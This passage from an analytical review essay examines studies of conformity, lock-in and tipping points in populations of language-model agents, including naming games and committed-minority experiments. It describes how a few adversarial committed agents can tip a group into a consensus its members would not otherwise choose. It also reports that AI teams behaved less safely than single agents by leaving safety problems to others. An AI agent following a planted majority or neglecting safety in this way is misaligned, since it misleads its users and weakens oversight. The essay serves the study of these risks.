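These percentages describe a list of pairs that the experimenters wrote, which includes near-duplicates on gun ownership, abortion, housing and the right to die. They don't estimate how often a working group of agents would face a question that can trap it. The comparison between models is more informative. De Marzo and colleagues put GPT-5 mini among the models with relatively high conformity strength, yet it had about half as many vulnerable pairs as Gemma 3 27B, presumably because its biases were stronger. So a population of agents that conform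 strongly can still be hard to trap.

When one model was biased towards an option, most of the others tended to be as well, especially those from the same family. De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training text and similar alignment training.

### What the checks establish

In direct tests, populations on the gender and energy pairs behaved as the theory predicted. The predicted thresholds at which committed agents flip a population also correlated strongly with the observed thresholds across all nine models.

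This success is not very surprising. The agents had no memory, and shuffling removed everything from the list except the counts and some noise. Each agent in the population was therefore answering the same prompt that De Marzo and colleagues had used to measure the curve, so its behaviour was bound to match. The tests could still have failed if the tanh had fitted badly or if fifty agents had been too few for an average to describe. But they mostly confirm that the group's behaviour can be predicted from the curve, and they don't test whether the same β and h would hold in a system with different prompts.

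Changing the prompt changed both β and h. De Marzo and colleagues tried five opening sentences with three models and three pairs. One sentence called the peers fellow AI assistants, another described a survey, and another described a group discussion. The curve kept its S-shape every time, but the two values changed enough that a pair could trap a population under one wording and not under another. The potential for lock-in seems to be general, but which topics are dangerous depends on the wording.

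All five versions kept the list of agents and their opinions, so they leave open whether β measures a response to peers or to repeated text. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this with six open-weight models on questions with right answers. The models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers when they were asked again, and 66.5% when the prompt also contained a wrong answer attributed to nobody. A list in which "B" appears forty times might therefore work partly by repetition. The list has the same effect either way, so the prediction doesn't change, but if that effect comes mostly from repetition, telling agents to distrust their peers may not do much to prevent it.

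Sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, appeared to make little difference. De Marzo and colleagues found nearly identical curves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in two models. Lowering the sampling temperature exaggerates whatever preference a model has between two answers, so if sampling caused the randomness in the curve, as heat does in a magnet, β should have been five times as high at 0.1 as at 0.5. The randomness probably comes from the lists. For a given order and set of names, the model's answer is almost fixed, but a different order can change it.

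Okawa tested temperatures up to 1.5 and found a strong effect. Debates at low temperatures locked into a biased consensus, and higher temperatures suppressed this lock-in. The finding that temperature doesn't matter therefore holds for the low range De Marzo and colleagues tested, but not necessarily for every setting developers use.

They also varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, conformity strength stayed level or rose slightly and bias shrank, so larger groups were, if anything, easier to trap. The 2025 paper found that β fell with group size for most models. The results may differ because the newer models handle long lists better, though neither paper tests this.

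When the peers are evenly split, an agent's choice depends on β multiplied by h, so a smaller h does not necessarily mean a weaker lean towards A. If β doubles and h halves, the agent leans towards A exactly as much as before, but a smaller opposing majority can overcome that lean.

### Do larger models conform more?

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. The 2025 paper supports that premise for older models. Groups of fifty agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks, so an inability to count apparently doesn't explain the gap.

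The newer evidence is weaker. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. The larger model had the higher β on most pairs in all three, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3 the larger model also had slightly stronger biases, which work against lock-in. The larger Qwen2.5 model had a much weaker bias as well as a higher β, so Qwen2.5 is the only family in which both changes clearly favour lock-in.

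Results from other tasks don't show a steady rise either:

- Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed 12 open-weight models simple images, such as coloured squares to match, along with other participants' wrong answers. Models of about 3 to 34 billion parameters conformed to a comparable degree. What mattered was the difficulty of the task. The closer the two colours were, the more the models conformed, even though they always answered correctly when alone.
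- Okawa's fits gave DeepSeek V3 the highest conformity strength and the GPT-4.1 models a negative one, meaning that they leaned away from the majority. The negative values are hard to square with Okawa's own debates between copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which came close to unanimity at low temperatures, so I would not lean on them heavily.
- Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on tasks such as building a sepsis triage tool and a news recommender. Teams behaved less safely, but the gap showed no clear trend with capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

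Jones attributes much of that gap to agents leaving safety problems for someone else, which is a different mechanism from conformity. Jones's result is still the closest thing here to a test of the forecast on recent models doing realistic work, and the forecast does poorly. Model size seems to raise β in some families when the options are bare labels, but any broader claim is a guess.

### From lock-in to safety

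De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee collective safety. They are right, since one clear case of lock-in is enough to show that there is no guarantee. The two-force model is not enough to establish their further claims that the agents behave well alone and that a tipped population would deviate from human values.

The experiments support claims of misalignment only in the sense of a group departing from what it usually chooses from an even start. The bias h doesn't measure what an agent prefers alone, because it comes from agents that were reading lists of peers, and it changes with the length of the list. Flint and colleagues found that populations can settle on a word their agents did not prefer alone, so h and solitary preference can favor opposite options. h also doesn't measure human values on the many pairs that have no right answer.

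The image experiments by Bellina and colleagues suggest that the trap could survive even if one option were plainly right. Some models gave the wrong answer almost every time when up to ten participants unanimously gave it, so a group that began unanimously wrong would probably stay wrong. But conformity dropped markedly when a fifth of the participants were right and nearly vanished when half were. In the two-force model, this puts the dividing point far toward the wrong side, so a group would fall into the trap only if a very large majority started out wrong. Bellina and colleagues didn't test populations of interacting agents, so nobody has checked this.

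Two details of the procedure matter more for questions about safety than for questions about pizza. First, an agent that declines to back either option keeps its previous opinion, and alignment training often teaches models to decline. If the experimenters assigned the agent B at the start, the other agents' lists still show it as a supporter of B. Second, the prompt names an option only if some agent on the list holds it. Once all fifty agents hold B, the prompt no longer mentions A, and an agent would have to think of it unprompted. That probably makes complete consensus harder to reverse than it would be in a system that restates both options each time.

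De Marzo and colleagues also switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum in the models that offered it, and asked only for the chosen opinion, so the agents could do almost no reasoning before answering. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority. We can't convert that result into a change in β, because the comparison covers only unanimous peers, one end of the curve. But the metastable region shrinks quickly as β falls and vanishes at β = 1, so even a moderate reduction could move many pairs out of it.

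Few working systems show every agent all the others' opinions. When Okawa let each agent see fewer of the others, the group's consensus weakened, as the theory predicts. Agents in working systems also exchange reasons, evidence and partial results, which a list of names and labels leaves out. An argument could strengthen or break a majority, and m does not capture which.

De Marzo acknowledges most of this. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports that he described the earlier study's setup as deliberately minimal, with no memory, stakes or correct answer, and that he expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That seems plausible when the goal is to agree, but a goal of being right or avoiding harm could just as well strengthen h.

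De Marzo also told Dolan that evaluating models one at a time reveals little about what a population will do. However, he and his colleagues predicted the behavior of populations of fifty agents from the answers of single agents shown lists of peer opinions.

The model also takes the wrong majority as given. The experimenters put it there in the lopsided runs, and a population with a clear bias seldom crosses the dividing point by itself from an even start. Lock-in matters in practice only if something pushes the group across, such as an early run of bad answers, a misleading shared document or a few agents that never change their position.

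## Tipping points and committed minorities

A few committed agents can push a population into a trap. A committed agent supports one option whatever the others do, perhaps because an attacker runs it or someone gave it a fixed instruction. In the two-force model, it only adds entries to the list that the other agents read, without offering any arguments.

### What the other agents see

De Marzo and colleagues describe the pressure with two numbers. The ratio z is the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, and s is the side they support, +1 for A and −1 for B. If m is the collective opinion of the ordinary agents alone, the opinion that everyone perceives is

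m_tot = (m + z·s) / (1 + z)

In the earlier example, fifty ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 settled with 49 on A, so m = 0.96. Adding ten agents committed to B gives z = 0.2. The population now has 49 As and 11 Bs, and the perceived opinion falls to 0.63. At that level, an ordinary agent still picks A 95% of the time. One or two more of them switch to B, which lowers the perceived opinion slightly, and the ordinary agents settle with about 47 on A, about two fewer than before.

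With ten agents beside fifty others, z is 0.2, but the ten make up 17% of the total. Most other studies report this share, which is z/(1 + z).

The formula depends on how large each group appears to agents, not on its actual size. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority that produces more than its share of the content looks larger than it is. An operator who counted agents but not their messages would underestimate the pressure from such a minority.

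### Where a state gives way

Ordinary agents respond to the perceived opinion, so they settle where m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)]. Rearranging the first formula gives m = m_tot + z(m_tot − s), and therefore

tanh[β(m_tot + h)] = m_tot + z(m_tot − s)

The left side is the same S-shaped curve as before. The right side is a straight line with slope 1 + z, and it passes through the point where both coordinates equal s, however many committed agents there are. Adding committed agents on B therefore swivels the line around the bottom left corner of the graph and makes it steeper. On the A side, the line rises towards the curve. The stable crossing where the group has been resting and the unstable crossing below it move together, meet and vanish. When they meet, the line and the curve have the same slope:

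1 + z = β·sech²[β(m_tot + h)], or z = β·sech²[β(m_tot + h)] − 1

Here sech² is shorthand for 1 − tanh². This condition and the equation above it together fix both z and m_tot, though only numerically.

In the example, the group switches from A to B at z ≈ 0.28, which takes 15 agents committed to B for 50 ordinary ones. It switches back to A at z ≈ 0.11, which takes 6 agents committed to A. The two thresholds are 22% and 10% of all agents, counting both committed and ordinary ones.

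Moving a group back to A is easier than moving it away because the agents lean towards A. Without committed agents, the dividing point lies at about 20 agents on A. A group resting at 49 agents on A is 29 away from that point, while a group resting at two is 18 away. The table gives the numbers for other values of β and h.

| Conformity strength and bias | Committed agents needed to move fifty off the favoured option | Committed agents needed to bring them back |
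|---|---|---|
| β = 2, h = 0 (no favourite) | 10 | 10 |
| β = 2, h = 0.1 | 15 | 6 |
| β = 3, h = 0.1 | 22 | 12 |
| β = 2, h = 0.3 | 27 | None |

Raising β from 2 to 3 raises both thresholds, because the same conformity that can trap a group in a bad state also makes a good state harder to overturn.

In the last row, 27 committed agents can still flip the group to B. But the group stays on B only while about six of them remain, and it returns to A on its own once they leave.

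A group shows little sign that it is about to tip. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 80% of the ordinary agents are still on A at the threshold, and the collapse starts slowly. With 15 committed agents, and ignoring chance, the ordinary agents take nearly twenty rounds to reach an even split (a round is again as many updates as there are ordinary agents). With 14, the group would stay on A without chance, but chance would probably tip a group of fifty before long.

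### Collective memory

A population shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its past. A piece of iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is gone. De Marzo and colleagues tested for hysteresis by adding committed agents to a group of fifty ordinary ones and later removing the committed agents. With 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification", the ordinary agents moved to that option and stayed there after the committed agents left. On energy, 225 committed agents shifted the group away from renewables, but it went back when they left, as the last row of the table would suggest. The later section on forecasting covers how well other populations recover.

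These agents have no memory, but earlier opinions still influence them. Each agent reads a list of the others' current opinions, which the others formed by reading earlier lists. Two populations with the same members and the same committed agents can therefore hold opposite opinions because their histories differ.

De Marzo and colleagues also varied the pressure gradually. They started with 30 committed agents on B, reduced them to none, built up to 30 on A, and then reversed these steps. The ordinary agents kept their opinions from one setting to the next. For Gemma 3 27B and the gender pair, the group flipped at different points on the first pass and the return, so over a range of settings it held a different opinion on each pass. A plot of opinion against pressure forms a loop, and physicists use the gap between its two sides to measure hysteresis.

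The sweep was fast, which makes the loop weaker evidence of two stable states than it looks. Each setting after the first lasted 75 updates, or one and a half per ordinary agent. A group that needs many rounds to switch positions would lag behind the changing pressure, which would widen the loop. Even a group with only one stable state could trace a thin loop this way. Chance can narrow the loop by flipping a group before the pressure reaches the threshold. The removal test is more convincing because the group held its new position with no pressure on it.

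The thresholds observed in these sweeps correlated strongly with the theory. They matched it closely on average, but individual pairs scattered around the predictions, so the formula describes the general pattern better than it predicts exactly when a particular group will flip. Tipping points in people seem to be at least partly predictable too. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* tested a threshold model in a large laboratory study where people's preferences changed gradually. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the study showed that measurable features of a population predict where its tipping point lies.

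De Marzo and colleagues write that in some cases, fewer than 10% adversarial agents can tip populations of fifty or more. Their main illustration added 35 adversarial agents to a population of fifty, making them 41% of the total. The 35 was not a measured minimum, and the sweep flipped the same pair with 30 or fewer. Still, the 10% figure does not describe a typical case.

They also say that these very low thresholds occur for pairs "deep in the metastable region", but their formula only partly supports this. Weakening the bias makes the favoured state easier to overturn, but strengthening conformity makes it harder. Five committed agents can move fifty ordinary ones off their favoured option only if β is below about 1.5, close to the value of 1 at which traps disappear. Very small groups can also move a population off the option it is biased against, if that state is barely stable.

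De Marzo and colleagues use what the group chooses from an even start as their standard, and by that standard the second case would be a rescue. The same calculation applies whether the committed agents support the better option or the worse one.

### Why theory says 10% and an experiment says 25%

Researchers studied committed minorities among people long before they did so among AI agents. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a model in which an agent can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. A speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that one. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed share who hold A.

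The threshold for the committed minority is 9.79% of the total population. Below it, the time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never switches. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. At the threshold, about 65% of the population still holds only B.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs typed a name for a pictured face, winning ten cents if they matched and losing ten if they didn't. After a group had settled on a name, confederates started entering the same alternative every time. In five groups the confederates made up 21% or less, and on average only 6% of the real participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25% to 31%, and most participants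 switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra one adopted the new name.

The difference from Xie's 10% comes largely from the rule for when an agent switches. In Xie's model, an agent using B can switch to A after hearing A twice. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, describe their model as identical except for this rule. Their agents use whichever name they heard most often in their last 12 interactions as listeners, a memory length that fits how the participants behaved. The threshold in their simulations is 24.2%.

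A quarter of a population can overturn a convention among agents who follow the majority because each agent sees only a sample of the names in use. If 24% of what an agent hears is the new name, about one memory in a hundred will contain seven or more instances of it by chance, which is a majority, and another three or four in a hundred will be tied. Some of those agents then say the new name, which puts more of it into other agents' memories. Applying the argument about the line and the curve to this rule also gives a threshold of about 24%, with only about a tenth of the ordinary agents converted when the old convention gives way. The theories for language models and for people therefore use the same mathematics but differ in the shape of the response curve.

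Memory length affects the threshold because it changes how often agents see a majority for the new name by chance. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold is a little over 10% when agents remember four interactions and about 40% when they remember a hundred. A longer memory makes the response curve steeper, as a higher β does. When agents follow the majority of their last 12 interactions, the curve is about as steep near an even split as it is with β = 2.7.

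The simulated threshold also depends on preference, and it drops below 10% if ordinary agents value the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, but people who quote the number often omit this.

### Thresholds among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar test with language models. They used the same kind of matching game as Flint and colleagues' group-size study, with letters instead of words and, for most models, the same five-encounter memory. Populations that started with empty memories tended to settle on one letter of a pair, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention (see the next section). To test stability, they filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced agents that always used the other.

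The thresholds ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B, which is a majority. The strong convention took more committed agents to overturn than the weak one. Populations running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents, so it was never stable for them.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the direction of change matters. It used the group-size study's measurements of how four models respond to each possible memory to simulate 10,000 agents choosing between words such as "old" and "young". When any agent could meet any other, overturning the strong convention took a larger committed group than overturning the weak one in 34 of 44 cases. The table gives median thresholds, excluding conventions that collapsed without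 any committed agents.

| Model | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

The gap is very large for Llama and small for Phi-4. Passaro and colleagues also found that thresholds depend on which agents can meet and where the committed ones are in the network.

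Individual pairs of conventions vary even more than these medians. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used labels for emotions as the competing conventions. In populations running a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the group from one label to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21% and 29%. Results were erratic in small populations, and the thresholds settled to constant values as the populations grew.

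The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies between models, so a single percentage for "AI agents" would mean very little, and the human figure is a poor substitute. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in a naming game with 24 agents and ten possible names. He could estimate a threshold for seven of them, and none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, no minority he tried, up to 40%, overturned the convention. These thresholds are rough because he tried only a few minority sizes.

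Some of the variation comes from how the experimenters defined success. For most models, Ashery and colleagues gave the committed agents thirty rounds to succeed, and required 95% of recent encounters to match. Centola and colleagues required more than half of the ordinary participants to switch. Change is slow near a threshold, so a short deadline makes a population look more resistant than it is. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, minorities of 25% to 30% eventually succeeded, but not reliably within 45 rounds.

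"Misaligned" has a narrow meaning in these naming games too. It means that a population has tipped onto the weak convention and away from the one it would normally choose when its agents start with empty memories. No human value depends on whether the agents say Q or M.

All of these studies also have agents choose between separate options, and tipping may look different when beliefs come in degrees. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revised their stated probability that a claim was true after hearing from a peer, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. Populations of four of the models ended up confident in false claims, a failure measured against the truth rather than the group's own preferences. In his analysis, each exchange moves the average opinion in a direction set by the model, and the starting opinions affect only how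 long the group takes to reach its final state. Such a population would have no second state to tip into, and past pressure would have no lasting effect. The two-force model behaves similarly when the bias is strong, as in the example with h = 0.3, so Dhayalkar's result may reflect strong biases in these models rather than a fault in the theory of tipping points.

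## How group size changes what a population settles on

The number of agents in a population affects how reliably it settles on its strong convention rather than the weak one, and small groups sometimes favour a different word from large ones.

### The naming game

Both results come from the naming game, a model of how a group can form a shared vocabulary without anyone deciding on it. Agents meet in random pairs, and each tries to say the same word as its partner. The 10% threshold for committed minorities comes from the simplest version of the game, limited to two words. In that version, each agent keeps a list of the words it has heard and, after a match, cuts the list to the matching word.

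Ashery and colleagues replaced the list with a prompt in which they described the agent's recent encounters with a single partner, "Player 2", and asked what "Player 1" should choose next.

The scoring (plus 100 for a match, minus 50 for a mismatch) rewards an agent for choosing the word its next partner is more likely to say. If the partner says A with probability 0.6, choosing A earns 40 points on average and choosing B earns 10. Neither word has a scoring advantage of its own, because a population that settles on B earns as much as one that settles on A.

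### A bias that the first choice doesn't show

In populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, three of the four models agreed on one letter by round 15, while Llama 2 70B took longer. A round has as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. When agents could pick from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, and the obvious cause was that single agents also overwhelmingly preferred it. But on a list of ten letters without A, populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured particular letters, even though the agents had no significant preference in their first choice.

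Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 70B when agents chose between only two letters, Q and M. Agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. After one encounter, they nearly always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it hadn't. By the third encounter, they chose M about 56% of the time.

The difference appears after two mismatches in a row, when an agent has played one letter, met a partner who played the other, switched, and failed to match again. Agents in this position copied their latest partner 85% of the time when that meant playing M, but only 45% of the time when it meant playing Q. Agents therefore play M slightly more often, their partners' memories contain more M's, and M's advantage grows.

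Interactions give the agents mixed memories, but each agent was already disposed to respond to those memories in a lopsided way. A tester could find this bias in a single agent by writing the memories into its prompt. So I think Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, was slightly off when he told City St George's that bias can emerge between agents just from their interactions.

### From single agents to a million

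Flint and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of the 1,365 possible memory states and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the two words in a table. Each simulated agent then looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word according to those probabilities. This makes it practical to simulate very large populations, and the simulations closely matched populations in which the models generated every answer.

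They did this for Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, none of which is near the frontier today. Each population ran on one model, and according to Quadir, population sizes ranged from two agents to a million. The eleven word pairs came from earlier work on social bias and included "man" and "woman". They ran most conditions 1,000 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each, and considered a population to have agreed once 98% of its recent encounters were matches.

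### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues compare an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word its population settles on. "Misalignment" here means a gap between those two, with no claim about human values. They found three kinds of gap:

- **Amplification.** Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations of 24 settled on "Mexican" more often than the lean alone would suggest. I would call this misalignment only loosely, since the group picks what its members already favoured.
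- **Creation.** GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay", mentioned earlier, appeared only from six agents upwards. Smaller populations kept the agents' own preference.

The simplest naming game, in which agents have a fixed lean, produces only amplification. Creation and reversal occur only if an agent's lean changes with what it remembers.

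Ten GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 72% of the time, which can't be explained by the slight lean that Flint and colleagues' definition of "neutral" allows in individual agents. That lean is somewhat under one percentage point. Among ten agents, even a one-point lean would add an average of only a tenth of a first choice for the favoured word, while chance alone typically shifts the count by one or two. In a population of 10,000, a one-point lean would add about 100 first choices, twice the typical chance variation, so it could plausibly decide the outcome.

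Which word a population settles on also depends on the model. Agents of all four models had nearly the same first-choice tendencies on "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Swapping one model for another with the same first-choice preferences could therefore reverse the group outcome.

These results come from a very simple task. In the variant where agents also exchange short justifications, Flint and colleagues again saw initially neutral populations develop a bias, which was stronger in larger groups. They haven't established whether reversal also occurs in this variant.

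### Why small groups are erratic

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. If two of three agents happen to start with the same word, the third soon hears mostly that word. The group agrees within a few rounds, before the agents' responses to mixed memories can have much effect. The outcome therefore reflects the agents' first-choice preferences and a lot of luck, which is probably why Llama's preference for "straight" survives in groups of five or fewer.

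In a large group, early luck averages out. The table compares the usual size of that luck with how GPT-4o populations behaved when using the words "White" and "African". The middle column is the standard deviation for agents that pick their first word by a fair coin toss.

| Agents | Typical chance departure from an even split | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 59.9% |
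| 10 | 16 points | 72.0% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 100% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the strong word wins whenever it makes up at least 45% of the first choices. If agents made those choices by coin toss, the strong word would start below 45% in 38% of runs with ten agents, about 14% with a hundred, and less than 0.1% with a thousand. In the real process, chance also affects later choices, but the pattern is much the same.

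Groups of intermediate size show both kinds of behaviour. Some runs quickly settle on one word or the other. Others stay mixed for a long time before settling on the strong word, so the time to agreement varies widely. In very large groups, nearly every run takes about the same time and ends the same way.

The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. For Llama and the pair "short" and "tall", two agents were enough. For QwQ and the pair "Black" and "White", the outcome still depended partly on chance in populations of around 10,000. QwQ agents showed no preference within any pair when alone, so their first choices can't be used to predict this size.

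### The equation for a very large population

With infinitely many agents there is no luck left, and a mean-field calculation can give the outcome. It tracks the share of agents in each memory state. Flint and colleagues write it as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The share of agents in memory state k is x_k, and the left side is how fast that share changes. The term −x_k accounts for agents leaving state k, because each new encounter replaces the oldest one in memory. The double sum accounts for agents entering state k. For each combination of states i and j, it multiplies the chance x_i x_j that an agent in state i meets one in state j by the probability P_k(i, j) that the first agent ends the meeting in state k. An agent whose memory looks the same afterwards is counted in both terms, as leaving and as entering. There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 states.

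The population stops changing when the two terms balance for every state. Full agreement on "African" is one such point, because when every memory contains only "African", every agent says "African" and no memory changes. Full agreement on "White" is another.

To find out whether a population would stay at one of these points, Flint and colleagues calculated what happens after a small disturbance, such as a few agents with a stray "White" in memory. The agreement is stable if the disturbance dies out. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the strong word was stable, and in some of these cases agreement on the other word was too.

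When both end states are stable, the one a population reaches depends on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a given end state is called its basin of attraction. A population whose agents have empty memories starts in the strong word's basin. Chance can move a small population into the other basin, but this almost never happens to a large one.

So a large group's outcome is certain only if the population starts fresh. A million agents whose memories were already full of the weak word could stay on it, if that agreement is stable. This is the same trap as in the two-force model, and it explains why some weak conventions in the earlier experiments collapsed on their own while others needed committed agents to dislodge them.

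Large groups don't always agree either. Among Llama agents given the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large populations stayed mixed. Something similar happened with "old" and "young". A developer who saw twenty Llama agents agree could therefore also be wrong to expect thousands to agree.

### When agents can see the whole group

In the naming game, an agent's prompt is the same length in a group of ten as in a group of a million. The agents behave identically at every size, so group size changes only how much chance affects the outcome. In the opinion experiments, each agent reads a list of everyone else's opinions, so a bigger group also means a longer prompt, which may change how the agents respond.

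De Marzo and colleagues varied group size from 20 to 500 agents, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini on three pairs of opinions. In larger groups, bias shrank while conformity strength held steady or rose slightly. They suggest that a long list of peers dilutes the agent's own bias. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Larger groups choose the favoured option more reliably in Flint and colleagues' study, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments they get stuck more easily on the option they lean against. The results differ mostly because the groups start in different places. When agents start with empty memories or an even split, a larger group is less likely to drift by chance towards the disfavoured option. When most agents already hold that option, a larger group is also less likely to leave it by chance. In both cases, the starting point determines the outcome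 more reliably as the group grows. The weaker bias in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments also somewhat widens the range of starting points that lead to the disfavoured option.

### How large a group can agree?

In an earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (the 2026 journal version of their paper on conformity without bias), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia report that conformity strength falls as groups grow, until agreement becomes practically unattainable. The study measures whether a group can reach a common position at all. The options were random letters, so no outcome counts as misaligned by any of the three standards.

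The preprint's experiment started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B, each with about ten chances to update its choice of letter. If the agents still disagreed after that, the group split in two by opinion, and each part repeated the process. After several splits, the remaining groups were small enough to agree.

The limit follows from the response curve. An agent whose peers all hold the same option picks the other one with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents close to agreement therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is one when

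β = ½ ln N

When β is above this threshold, the last dissenter soon joins the majority by chance and the group becomes unanimous. Below it, new dissenters appear faster than existing ones rejoin the majority, and the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size. The threshold is about 2 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

By this measure, the largest group that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models had higher limits, but this trend is based on a handful of models from 2024 or earlier, and the agreement time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

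A group above this limit can still be close to consensus. A thousand agents with β = 2 would fail the test with about 980 of them on the same option. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, describes groups above the limit as splitting into two factions, but that split reflects the experimenters' test, which a group fails if even one agent dissents. Such a group could still act on its majority's view. Lock-in depends on whether β stays above 1, the point below which no lasting majority forms. In larger groups of some of the weaker models, β did fall below 1.

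The comparison with people is also loose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compare their limits on group size with Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200. That number is a debated estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. As ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices.

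### Being paid to match

The naming game and the opinion experiments also differ in whether agents have an incentive to agree, which affects what they can show about alignment. A naming-game agent is told to maximise its points, and it earns points by saying what its partner says. It is therefore following its instructions when it drops "straight" for "gay" because its recent partners said "gay". An agent in the opinion experiments follows the majority even though it is neither rewarded for agreeing nor told to agree.

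So the opinion experiments are better evidence that social influence can override what an agent would otherwise choose, while the naming game better shows which option a group settles on when agreement is the goal. The reward explains why the agents agree, but both words earn the same reward, so it can't explain why GPT-4o populations agree on "his" and QwQ populations on "her".

The two set-ups also give agents different information. A naming-game agent can't see a majority and has to infer one from at most five partners, which is part of why luck matters so much in small groups.

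### Had the models seen the game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the shared conventions may not be emergent. They point out that the simulation code contains the list-shortening rule of the original naming game, which favours words that have already matched. They also worry, more generally, that the models were trained on descriptions of such games and may be reproducing that material.

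Researchers showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked each ten times whether it recognised the set-up, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and said to repeat a winning choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the list-shortening rule as a standard part of the game. To address the larger charge of data leakage, the researchers asked the models a further question, and every response said that the game had two players. The models' advice to stick with the first winning word works for two players. In a population, it would leave different pairs stuck on different words, so the models can't have been following it rigidly. The reply also cites the committed minorities that overturn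 conventions and the Llama populations that abandon the weak convention by themselves.

The complaint about the code no longer matters much, because populations still converge in Flint and colleagues' simulations, which have no list to shorten. In those simulations, an agent's choice depends only on its memory and the model's stored probabilities.

The leakage argument is stronger against the claim that agreement is spontaneous. A population will usually agree on a word if its agents keep a word after a match and switch after a mismatch, and a model could easily have learned that habit from descriptions of games. Two of the points in the reply don't rule this out. Agents almost always kept a word that had just matched, and they reached wider agreement because they dropped it when it failed. A model that understood the game should also give way to a committed minority, because the best answer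 to partners who keep saying M is M.

Leakage explains much less about collective bias. No published account of the naming game could have caused Llama to favour M over Q, or caused two models with the same first-choice preferences to settle on opposite pronouns. These biases presumably also come from training in some way, but not from memorised results.

The objection is serious for anyone who uses these populations as stand-ins for people, although Barrie and Törnberg note that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The origin of a habit matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because deployed agents have the same training. The origin would matter more if the habit appeared only when a model recognised the game, since the habit might then be absent from ordinary tasks.

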